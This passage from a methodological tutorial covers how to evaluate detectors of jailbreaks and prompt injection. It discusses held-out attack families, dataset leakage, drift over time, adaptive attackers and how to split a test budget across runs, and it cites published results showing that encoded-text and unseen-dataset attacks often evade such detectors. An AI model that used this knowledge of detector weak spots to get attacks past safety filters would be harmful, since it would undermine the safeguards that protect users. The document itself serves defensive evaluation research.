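5. Put the family back, remove the next one, and repeat until each has had its turn.

It also helps to train one detector on all four families and test it on new samples from each. Otherwise, a low score could just mean that the removed family is hard to detect even after training on it.

During co-training, the attacker may generate attacks from the removed family on its own, so the researchers would have to search its output for them and keep them out of the detector's training. Leave-one-family-out also trains four separate detectors, so it tests the training method rather than the finished detector the researchers want to use. To test the finished detector, they would need a family that appeared in none of its 40 rounds.

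Suppose the detection rates are 97% for role-play, 95% for rewording, 96% for translation and 52% for encoded text. A security team that saw only the 85% average would expect to miss about one attack in seven, but attackers who switched to encoded text would get through almost half the time. The average is also very uncertain. If we treat the four families as a random sample of the attacks that might appear, the 95% confidence interval is 85% plus or minus 35 points. Researchers should therefore report the worst family's detection rate beside the mean, along with the number of attacks in that family, since a small family can score badly by chance.

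### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on entire datasets held out of training. The 18 public datasets contained 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. The main detector was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a language model's internal signals as the model processes the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. With three other language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

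Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Trained on the same source | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and benign) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (attacks and benign) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (benign emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and benign) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
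| Deepset (attacks and benign) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, but differences of 15 to 25 points are too large to be sampling error. The Enron row shows false alarms on ordinary emails. The probe flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on others from the same collection, and 17.4% when it hadn't.

Fomin merged two of the datasets, leaving 17 held-out tests with an average accuracy of 80.6%. Accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% on a set of harmless instructions. Five of the 17 datasets contain no attacks and mostly raise the average. On the six that contain only attacks, the probe caught 73% on average. Results also depended on the language model. The probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

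The drop is likely partly because datasets are easy to tell apart. Using the probe's own inputs, a simple classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset 89% of the time. If a dataset contains only attacks, recognising its formatting is enough to get every label right. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also dropped by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with benign prompts. In a related detector, removing 14 signals that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies changed held-out results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

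The drop in AUROC may slightly overstate how much worse the probe ranks prompts. Fomin pooled scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.8 from one may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a much better result. Its detector, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to extract the hidden instructions a developer gives a language model. In a leave-one-family-out test with four families, it caught 99.98% of attacks on average and at least 99.9% of every family, with no false alarms. This is good evidence that AdvGuard doesn't depend on any one of the four. But all four have the same goal, and four is too few to support conclusions about families in general. Even if they were a random sample, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that at most about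 53% of all families defeat the detector. The benign prompts for training and testing also came from the same pool, so the study doesn't show whether false alarms would stay at zero on prompts from elsewhere.

### How leakage defeats the split

A held-out test is only informative if the training data doesn't contain essentially the same attacks. Benchmark designers often produce attacks by using a template to insert an instruction into a benign text, as *PromptShield* (2025) does. If researchers make 5,000 attacks from 20 templates and split them at random, almost every template will appear in both the training and test sets, and the detector can pass by recognising templates. Researchers can prevent this by splitting the templates before generating the attacks.

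In Mosscap, every attack follows the same system prompt, which gives the model a secret password to protect. A detector trained on part of Mosscap can learn to flag that prompt, which may explain some of the drop from 99.5% to 79.4%. A smaller dataset, Gandalf, uses the same prompt, so Fomin merged the two to keep that prompt out of the training data when Mosscap was held out.

Attack families with different names can also be closely related. Tehabsim and colleagues list twelve jailbreak families, but three of them use the same persuasive paraphrasing method and differ only in which model wrote the text. They sort the twelve into eight kinds. Training a detector on two of the three paraphrasing families and testing it on the third would show whether it generalizes to text from another model, not to a new attack method.

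Fomin measured this effect by holding out whole categories. When only AdvBench or HarmBench was missing from training, the probe caught 71.1% of the harmful requests in the missing dataset, compared with 44.6% when both were missing. But removing related data doesn't always hurt. Accuracy on one set of email attacks rose by 9.9 points when the other datasets of hidden instructions were also removed. Researchers can check for leakage from related datasets by finding the closest training example to each held-out attack and reporting detection separately for attacks with a near match.

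Benign data can also leak. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) combined about 3,900 jailbreaks from two public collections with 19,650 benign prompts from WildChat, a record of real conversations with chatbots. Only 54 of the jailbreaks appeared in WildChat, so a detector could do well by learning how WildChat prompts differ from everything else. One of the jailbreak collections had its own benign prompts, but Piet and colleagues excluded them because they came mostly from role-play forums and were not typical of ordinary use. Leaving them out makes the benign data more realistic, but it also removes harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes such prompts in one of its held-out tests and omits them from another, which helps distinguish missed attacks from oversensitivity to suspicious wording.

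The last kind of leakage comes from the researchers' own choices. If they pick the threshold that works best on the held-out family, they use information that a defender facing a new attack wouldn't have. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that avoids this by fixing one threshold at a low false-alarm rate, removing duplicates across datasets, and then checking whether the threshold still works on each held-out dataset.

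Fomin's results for the three other language models have a mild version of the problem, because Fomin chose which layer to read using held-out accuracy. Such choices matter. On Llama-3.1-8B, average held-out accuracy varied from 71.6% to 82.3% between layers and reading positions. The true drop for the other models is probably somewhat larger than reported.

### Unseen actors and later periods

Tian and Rizoiu kept eight of their 20 Twitter campaigns out of all training, and reported the results as F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged cases that are attacks, with recall $R$, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

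$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Their version, macro F1, averages the F1 scores for attacks and benign cases. Suppose a detector sees 100 attacks and 100 benign cases, misses 60 attacks and raises 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.53 for attacks and 0.72 for benign cases, so its macro F1 is 0.63. A detector with 10 misses and 60 false alarms would also score 0.63, so the score doesn't show which error is more common. Tossing a coin for each case gives about 0.50 on a balanced test set.

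| Detector | New accounts from training campaigns | Known actor, later period | Unseen actor | Unseen actor, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static training on 12 campaigns | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Co-trained with evasion agents | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Full IO-AI method | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Static training and the full method score almost the same on accounts from familiar campaigns. On an unseen actor's later period, the static detector does no better than chance, while the full method still scores 0.74. The co-trained detector, which most resembles the one in the running example, scores only five points higher than static training on unseen actors and five points lower on familiar campaigns. Training against one adaptive attacker seems to have helped much less here than training against a varied population.

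IOHunter, a published detector that combines the text of posts with links between accounts, comes within 0.02 of the full method on unseen actors. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, about 0.03, so the full method's lead over IOHunter isn't well supported, though its large improvement over static training is. The variation between seeds also doesn't show how much the scores depend on the choice of actors. The held-out campaigns seem to include only two or three actors missing from the training list, depending on whether Russia's military intelligence agency (GRU) and Internet Research Agency (IRA) count separately. Other unseen actors might give quite different scores.

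An average across archives can hide poor detection in one of them. With thresholds set to a 10% false-alarm rate, the statically trained detector caught 93% of accounts in an archive of Chinese operations but 42% in the GRU archive. The full method raised the GRU figure to 73%, but that archive has only 51 accounts, so the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 83%. The static detector may have missed GRU accounts because they retweeted rarely and mostly posted by hand through Twitter's website.

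A detector can do worse over time even when the actors are familiar. Tian and Rizoiu trained detectors on data up to 2020 and tested them on 2021, then repeated the test with 2020 removed from training. The static detector's score fell from 0.74 to 0.55, and the full method's from 0.86 to 0.79. A detector can therefore score much better on data from the month after training ends than on data from a year later.

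Piet and colleagues found a smaller change for jailbreaks. A detector trained on the first month of their data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Their 3,000 main test prompts came from only 76 jailbreak texts, each combined with many harmful requests, and popular texts appeared repeatedly. The 5.5% therefore averages over old and new jailbreaks. If a tenth of the later attacks used new texts and the detector missed half of those, the overall miss rate would be 5% even if it caught every older jailbreak. Reporting the miss rate for texts that first appeared after training would show how well the detector handles new jailbreaks.

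### Unforeseen attacks and regular updates

Researchers on image classifiers raised the same problem earlier. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, objected that most defences were tested on the kind of attack they had trained against, usually a small change to each pixel. They assembled six other attacks, including ones that add fog or snow to a picture or warp its shape, and adjusted each to do as much damage as possible. For attack $A$ at six strengths $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_6$, they scored a network by

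$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_k \text{accuracy under } A \text{ at strength } \epsilon_k}{\sum_k \text{best accuracy after training against } A}.$$

A score of 100 means the network resists the attack as well as networks trained specifically against it. Testing at six strengths matters because one network seemed to resist warping when the distortion was small but failed when it was larger.

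Kang and colleagues then trained networks against pixel changes of increasing size. Raising the limit on the size of these changes from 4 to 16 improved the score against them from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the average score over the six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. The best network in that comparison averaged 50.7, about half of what training against each attack would achieve.

If a detector can't handle every future attack, the next best thing is to update it quickly. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study this under the name continual adaptive robustness. Let $K(t)$ be the set of attacks that the defender knows about at time $t$, and let $h_t$ be the model in use. Its loss is

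$$\mathcal L(h_t,t)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)}\ell\big(h_t(P(x)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $P(x)$ is the input after attack $P$ and $\ell$ measures the error. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can use the best attack for each input. If two attacks each succeed on 10% of inputs, and these are different inputs, the combined failure rate is 20%.

The defence meets the definition if the loss stays below a limit $\delta_{\text{known}}$ in normal times and below a looser limit $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ for a grace period $\Delta t$ after the defender discovers a new attack. For a detector, this requires measuring how well it detects the new attack family before the update, the same family after the grace period, and all the older families after the update.

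It is easy to forget to retest the detector on old kinds of attack after training it on a new one. Suppose an update raises detection of encoded text from 52% to 94% but lowers detection of role-play from 97% to 80%. A report covering only encoded text would make the update look like a success. Dai and colleagues found that image classifiers lose resistance to old attacks when they train further on new ones. The classifiers lost less resistance when training included a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's outputs.

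This definition measures time from when the defender learns of an attack, so an attack that succeeds unnoticed for a year doesn't count against the defence. Piet and colleagues' weekly updates have a similar problem. Each week, their detector labels that week's prompts and retrains on its own labels. On their data, this worked as well as using human labels and caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. But if the detector labels every example of a new jailbreak as benign, retraining teaches it to keep doing so. Piet and colleagues accept that the method fails on completely new attacks, so they add a separate monitor. The monitor takes a prompt that produced a harmful answer, swaps in other harmful requests, and checks whether the model answers those too. It misses more attacks overall than the retrained detector but found some that the detector had missed.

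### Choice, reuse and adaptation

Researchers can only hold out families that somebody has already thought of, and the choice of families can decide the result. Leaving encoded text out of the four-family example raises the average from 85% to 96%. It can also be hard to judge in advance which families differ most from those in training. Tian and Rizoiu measured the distance between groups of accounts based on their posting behaviour, and detectors generally did worse on more distant groups. But static training missed 58% of the GRU's accounts, although the GRU was the group closest to the IRA, which was well represented in training.

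A held-out family also becomes a less useful test as researchers reuse it. Kang and colleagues ask others not to train on their six attacks, since the test would then no longer measure robustness to unforeseen attacks. But reuse can make results misleading even if nobody trains on the family. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a detector, tests each on the same held-out family, and keeps the best. As with choosing the best checkpoint, part of the winner's score is luck, which a retest on new samples from that family would remove. If the versions also differ in how well they handle that family, the team has selected one that suits it, and a retest won't correct for that. The score is then accurate for that family but too optimistic for others. The team can avoid this by leaving one family unused until the end, as long as it doesn't revise the detector afterwards and test on that family again.

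Held-out attacks don't adapt to the detector either. Fomin warns that a classifier whose performance drops only slightly on new datasets may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. Researchers can combine the two tests by letting a fresh attacker use techniques from the held-out family. In the running example, the attacker could search for the encoding that works best against the frozen detector. If the detector catches 90% of ready-made encoded attacks but only 30% after this search, the 90% figure is weak evidence of its security.

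### Attacks outside the threat model

A developer might object that a detector should be judged only against its stated threat model. Piet and colleagues, for example, restrict their claim to human-written jailbreaks that work with many different requests and fit into one message. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector or doesn't adapt to it. An attack spread over ten messages would not refute their results.

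The objection is convincing when the threat model limits what an attacker can do, but much weaker when the "threat model" is a list of the methods in the training data. In the running example, a claim about any English text of up to 200 words covers role-play, rewording and codes, even if the co-trained attacker never used them. If encoded text gets past the detector, the claim is false. The researchers could narrow the claim to reworded instructions, but they would have to state that limit before the test, and the result would be less useful to a security team.

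Some limits on a threat model are predictions about what attackers will do. Piet and colleagues exclude jailbreaks that a program optimises because they consider them rarer, more expensive and harder to produce. That was a reasonable basis for choosing data from 2023, but such attacks can become cheap once someone publishes a tool, and Piet and colleagues expect new techniques to appear. Tests outside the threat model are therefore worth running, even though a failure wouldn't refute the paper's claim. A company that knows its detector misses half of all encoded attacks can block encoded text by other means or watch for it in its logs.

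## Dividing a test budget among runs, attackers and attack families

Training runs, fresh attackers and tests on new attack families all use computing time, so more of one leaves less for the others. Suppose the researchers in the running example have a budget of 150 attacker runs, where an attacker run means training one fresh attacker against a frozen detector. A detector run, meaning all 40 rounds of the original loop, takes as much computing time as 25 attacker runs, and the budget includes the run that produced their existing detector. The best way to divide the budget depends on which quantity they want to estimate.

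### Choosing what to estimate

| Quantity | Who needs it | How to spend the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate over training runs | Researchers comparing training methods | Several detectors, with a few attackers on each |
| Share of runs that meet a required level | A company that will keep retraining | As many detectors as possible, with enough attackers to grade each one |
| Worst miss rate of one checkpoint | A company about to deploy that checkpoint | One detector, with as many varied attackers as possible |

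The share of acceptable runs takes the most testing to estimate of the three. Suppose a company accepts a detector if fresh attackers get less than 25% of their attacks past it on average. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of runs are acceptable, the company would need to test 29 runs and find all of them acceptable, since $0.9^{29}\approx 5\%$.

Testing each detector with too few attackers also biases the measured share of acceptable runs. If detectors' true miss rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, about 89% of runs are acceptable. But if attackers add another 4 points of variation and each detector faces only one, the measured share will be about 81%, no matter how many detectors the company trains. With five attackers per detector, it will be about 87%.

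### The nested design

For the average, the researchers train $D$ detectors, train $A$ fresh attackers against each, and test each attacker on $n$ cases. The result of case $k$ for attacker $j$ on detector $i$ is

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+T_i+U_{ij}+e_{ijk},$$

where $\mu$ is the method's average miss rate, $T_i$ is the effect of the detector run, $U_{ij}$ is the effect of the attacker and $e_{ijk}$ is the noise of a single case. Call their variances $\sigma_D^2$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_C^2$. The overall average contains $D$ independent detector effects, $DA$ attacker effects and $DAn$ case effects, so its variance is

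$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{DA}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{DAn}.$$

Using more detectors shrinks all three terms. Using more attackers per detector shrinks only the second and third, and using more cases per attacker shrinks only the third.

Survey statisticians solved this budget problem long ago. Snijders (2001), in *Sampling*, gives the example of a study of 100 patients, which costs much less if they come from 10 hospitals than from 99. But patients in the same hospital tend to be alike, so sampling more from each adds less information. Here, detectors correspond to hospitals and attackers to patients.

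If a detector run costs $c_D$ and an attacker run costs $c_A$, the budget is $B=D(c_D+Ac_A)$. Ignoring case noise and substituting for $D$ gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{B}\,(c_D+Ac_A)\Big(\sigma_D^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{A}\Big).$$

When we multiply this out, only two terms depend on $A$. One is $Ac_A\sigma_D^2$, which grows with $A$, and the other is $c_D\sigma_A^2/A$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

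$$A^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_D}{c_A}\times\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_D^2}}.$$

The total budget has dropped out, so a team with more money should train more detectors and keep the same number of attackers on each. If both standard deviations are 4 points, $A^*=\sqrt{25}=5$. A detector with its five attackers then costs 30, and the budget covers five of them:

| Detectors | Attackers on each | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
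|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 4.0 points | none |
| 2 | 50 | 2.9 points | ± 36 points |
| 3 | 25 | 2.4 points | ± 10 points |
| 4 | 12 | 2.1 points | ± 6.6 points |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 points | ± 5.4 points |

The intervals shrink much faster than the standard errors because the researchers also have to estimate the spread between detectors. With $D$ detectors they have only $D-1$ degrees of freedom for this estimate, as the textbook chapter *Two-stage cluster random sampling* notes for clusters in general, and Student's t-distribution gives much wider intervals when $D$ is small. Snijders warns that the usual planning approximation leaves out this effect, which is another reason to prefer more detectors here.

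The first row is the most misleading in practice. We know its standard error is 4.0 points only because the example assumes a detector variance, which researchers with one detector can't estimate. They would see a spread of 4 points across 125 attackers, divide by $\sqrt{125}$ and report a standard error of about 0.4 points, a tenth of the true figure.

Case noise makes little difference in this example. With a miss rate of 20% and 100 independent cases per attacker, it raises the standard error of the five-by-five design from 1.96 to 2.12 points. But the formula assumes that every attacker has its own cases. If all 25 attackers pursue the same 100 goals, an unusually easy set of goals raises every result, and training more detectors won't average that out. Using a single judge model to mark all the attacks creates the same problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies tests marked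 by language models, finds that when judges favour different systems, adding test items doesn't help and only adding judges does.

### When the variances are unknown

The formula needs $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_A$, which the researchers don't know before they run the test. They could estimate both with a pilot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a pilot of 30 exam questions to decide how to divide further model calls among questions, prompt wordings and repeats, which roughly halved the error. Exam questions take little compute, but a pilot of two or three detectors would use up about half the budget here.

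Such a small pilot also gives poor estimates. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separated the effects of seeds, maps and evaluation noise for agents in a grid world, and its interval for the seed variance included zero. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which noise from a small pilot could make a tailored allocation less efficient than an equal split.

It seems better to check a design against a range of plausible values. The previous examples of seed variation ran from about 0.2 points for image classifiers to 12 for Territory Paint Wars. If attackers vary by 4 points throughout, the two extreme designs compare as follows:

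| True spread between detectors | 1 detector, 125 attackers | 5 detectors, 5 attackers each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 12 points | 12.0 points | 5.4 points |

The five-by-five design loses 0.4 points of precision if the detectors are nearly identical and gains 6.6 if they vary a lot. A team that can't guess how much its detectors will vary should therefore train several.

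### Why one deployed checkpoint reverses the advice

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls results from one seed "an anecdote", which is fair if the claim is about a training method. For a company about to deploy a particular checkpoint, detectors from other runs are irrelevant. The company can drop the term $\sigma_D^2/D$, and adding a second detector would mean running 25 fewer attackers. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as much as possible between runs, but they say their framework doesn't apply to a model that is already given.

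The company also needs the worst result, not the average. If attackers' miss rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of five attackers will reach about 25% and the best of 125 about 30%. Attackers with different methods and starting points may do even better, so the company should include several kinds. It should also reserve some budget to continue training any attacker that is still improving.

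None of the intervals in this section apply to the worst case. An interval for the average is computed from the spread of the results, but we can't use the spread among attackers that failed to estimate how much better an untried one would do. The company can only report the highest miss rate it found as a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate.

### Calculating the interval

The simplest way to analyse a nested test is to average the results over each detector's attackers and treat the $D$ averages as the data. Their spread already includes the attacker and case noise, so there is no need to estimate the three variances separately. The usual interval from Student's t-distribution then applies.

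The bootstrap is a common alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution. It treats the observed results as a stand-in for all possible results and draws new samples from them. For a nested test, the draws have to follow the levels of the design:

1. Draw five detectors at random from the five, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn detector, draw five of its own attackers with replacement.
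3. For each drawn attacker, draw its test cases with replacement, and calculate the overall average.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

Skipping the first step is the serious mistake. If the researchers pooled the 25 attackers and drew from them directly, the standard error would be about 1.1 points instead of 2.0. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) shows why with a formula for seeds, environments and trajectories. Pooling divides the seed variance by the total number of results instead of the number of seeds.

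Sellam and colleagues give a real example of how resampling only one source of variation can overstate the evidence. They compared two ways of using altered training text to reduce gender bias in BERT, with 25 seeds for each. When they resampled only the seeds, the difference had a p-value of 0.005, which most readers would take as strong evidence. Resampling only the test items gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, which is weak evidence of a difference. Because every model faced the same test items, they drew one set of items for each resample and applied it to all the drawn models. Researchers whose attackers share a list of goals should do the same with the goals.

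The bootstrap does poorly with few runs, because five detectors don't adequately represent all the detectors the method could produce. In the five-by-five design, its interval would typically be about ±3.7 points, compared with ±5.4 from the t-distribution. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested how many runs the bootstrap needs. They collected 200 runs of one algorithm on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs and checked how often the resulting intervals contained the right answer. Their stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each game, gave reliable intervals from about ten runs per game but intervals that were too narrow with three.

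Ten runs probably aren't enough for a single detector task. Agarwal and colleagues pooled scores across 26 games, and they say their method is less useful for one task with few runs. In an example with one task and ten runs, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that four kinds of interval were too optimistic and missed the true average, and that bootstrap intervals needed about 20 runs to be accurate. For five detectors, the t-interval is safer, with all five averages listed beside it.

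Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It makes comparisons between game-playing methods more stable, but it's a poor choice for a detector because a security team needs to know about runs that fail badly. Their other suggestion, a plot of the share of runs that score above each possible value, still shows those failures.

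### Comparing two training methods

Suppose a team tries 50 settings for its own training method and uses a rival method with its default settings. If the miss rate varies across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 50 will beat a typical one by about 4.5 points, even if the two methods are equally good. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of tuning trials and the same attack budget.

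Tuning also affects the interval. Most teams choose settings once and then repeat training with different seeds, so all the runs share whatever was lucky or unlucky about those settings. Bouthillier and colleagues show that if results from such runs have variance $V$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of an average over $k$ runs is

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

The second term doesn't vanish as $k$ grows. With a standard deviation of 4 points and $\rho=0.25$, five runs give a standard error of 2.5 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 2.0. In their experiments, varying only the initial weights was never much better than two fully independent repetitions, however many runs they did.

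Tuning again for every run solves this problem but takes far more compute. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours to do it for 100 runs, compared with 21 hours when they tuned only once. Tuning once came closest to tuning every run when they varied everything else, including the data split and data order, so a team that tunes once should vary these along with the seed. A claim that covers only the published settings avoids the problem, because the settings are then part of the method.

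Bouthillier and colleagues suggest comparing two methods by estimating how often a run of one beats a run of the other. They would call a method better if this probability is convincingly above 50% and could plausibly be 75% or more. In simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing one run of each missed about 75%. A five-run comparison will miss a share between these two, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the methods are equal.

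### Attack families as fixed groups

Adding attack families to the nested design as a fourth level, with their own variance, would treat them as a random sample of all possible families, which they aren't. Snijders similarly points out that patients from clinics that volunteer for a study can represent other patients only if nothing that led to their selection is related to what the study measures. Attack families usually become known because they worked against somebody's system or because examples were easy to collect, and both reasons are likely to be related to how well a detector handles them.

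Statisticians call groups that researchers choose deliberately strata. The bootstrap keeps every stratum in every sample and resamples only the results within each one, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does for puzzles with three, four and five blocks. In a test of detectors, each detector is tested against every attack family, so when the bootstrap draws a detector, it has to include that detector's results on all the families.

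This choice greatly changes the interval. In the earlier example, where a detector did well on three families and poorly on encoded text, treating the four as a random sample gave an average detection rate of 85% plus or minus 35 points. With 500 independent attacks from each family, treating them as strata gives 85% plus or minus 1.3 points. The narrow interval is correct for an equal mixture of these four families but provides no information about a fifth. The wide interval is meant to cover unknown families, but it assumes that the four were drawn at random, which they were not. Researchers can name the families and report the narrow interval for each, so that readers can apply their own weights.

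Moving test cases towards the family with the most variable results barely helps. The ideal split would put 46% of the 2,000 attacks into encoded text but only narrow the interval from 1.3 to 1.2 points. Equal numbers are simpler and prevent any family from having too few attacks to interpret its results.

### When a second run costs too much

A team that can't afford another full run still has some cheaper options. The costs below are in attacker runs and exclude any attackers used to test the new detectors:

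| Partial remedy | Cost | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Five repeats with a smaller model, at a tenth of the cost | 12.5 | Whether full-size detectors vary as much |
| Five restarts from round 30, with new seeds | 31 | Differences that arise in the first 30 rounds |
| 25 fresh attackers on the one detector | 25 | Every other detector the method could produce |
| Testing the last ten checkpoints on the same attacks | Almost nothing | Any other training history |

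Smaller repeats are the only option in the table that varies the whole procedure. They are most convincing when the team runs them at two sizes and finds a similar spread at both, though a large model might still behave differently.

Restarts from a shared checkpoint can show that a method is unstable, but not that it is stable. If five restarts from round 30 end with miss rates between 10% and 40%, the method is clearly unstable, but if they all end near 20%, they may agree because they share the same training up to round 30. Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in systems built on their 25 BERT models and got correlations from 0.1 to 0.7. Much of that variation came from pretraining, and they would have missed it by repeating only the final stage on one BERT model.

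Some evidence supports using checkpoints as a substitute for seeds. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten language models with different initial seeds and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs. But this was ordinary training, and in co-training the attacker changes too, so the variation between checkpoints could be larger or smaller than the variation between runs.

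### The running example rewritten

Suppose the researchers choose the five-by-five design and also test each detector on ready-made attacks from two families that they kept out of training. These results are invented:

| Detector | Average miss rate, five fresh attackers | Highest miss rate | Encoded attacks caught | Translated attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 18% | 24% | 55% | 94% |
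| 2 | 15% | 19% | 61% | 95% |
| 3 | 26% | 33% | 39% | 88% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 48% | 93% |
| 5 | 21% | 27% | 57% | 95% |

The five averages have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the 95% interval for the method's average is $20\pm 2.78\times 4.1/\sqrt5$, or 15% to 25%. Four of the five detectors meet the company's limit of 25%. With so few runs, the researchers can only be 95% confident that more than about a third of all runs would meet it, so they leave this figure out of the claim. They also drop the word "converges", because none of these tests examines whether training has settled. The new claim, with invented figures throughout, reads:

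> We trained five detectors with the same settings and different seeds, and report all five. Each reached 95% to 96% accuracy against the attacker it trained with. We then froze each detector and trained five new attackers against it. The attackers saw only the detector's labels, could send any text of up to 200 words that carried the harmful instruction, and had 10,000 queries per attack. On average, 20% of their attacks got through (95% interval for the method's average: 15% to 25%). We expect a new training run to average between 8% and 32%. The most successful attacker got 33% of its attacks through, which is a lower bound on the worst case. At the same threshold, the detectors flagged 2.1% of ordinary messages (1.7% to 2.5%). We also tested them on ready-made attacks from two families we had kept out of training and tuning. They caught 93% of the translated attacks (89% to 97%) and 52%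 of the encoded ones (41% to 63%). We did not test attackers who can read the detector's weights.
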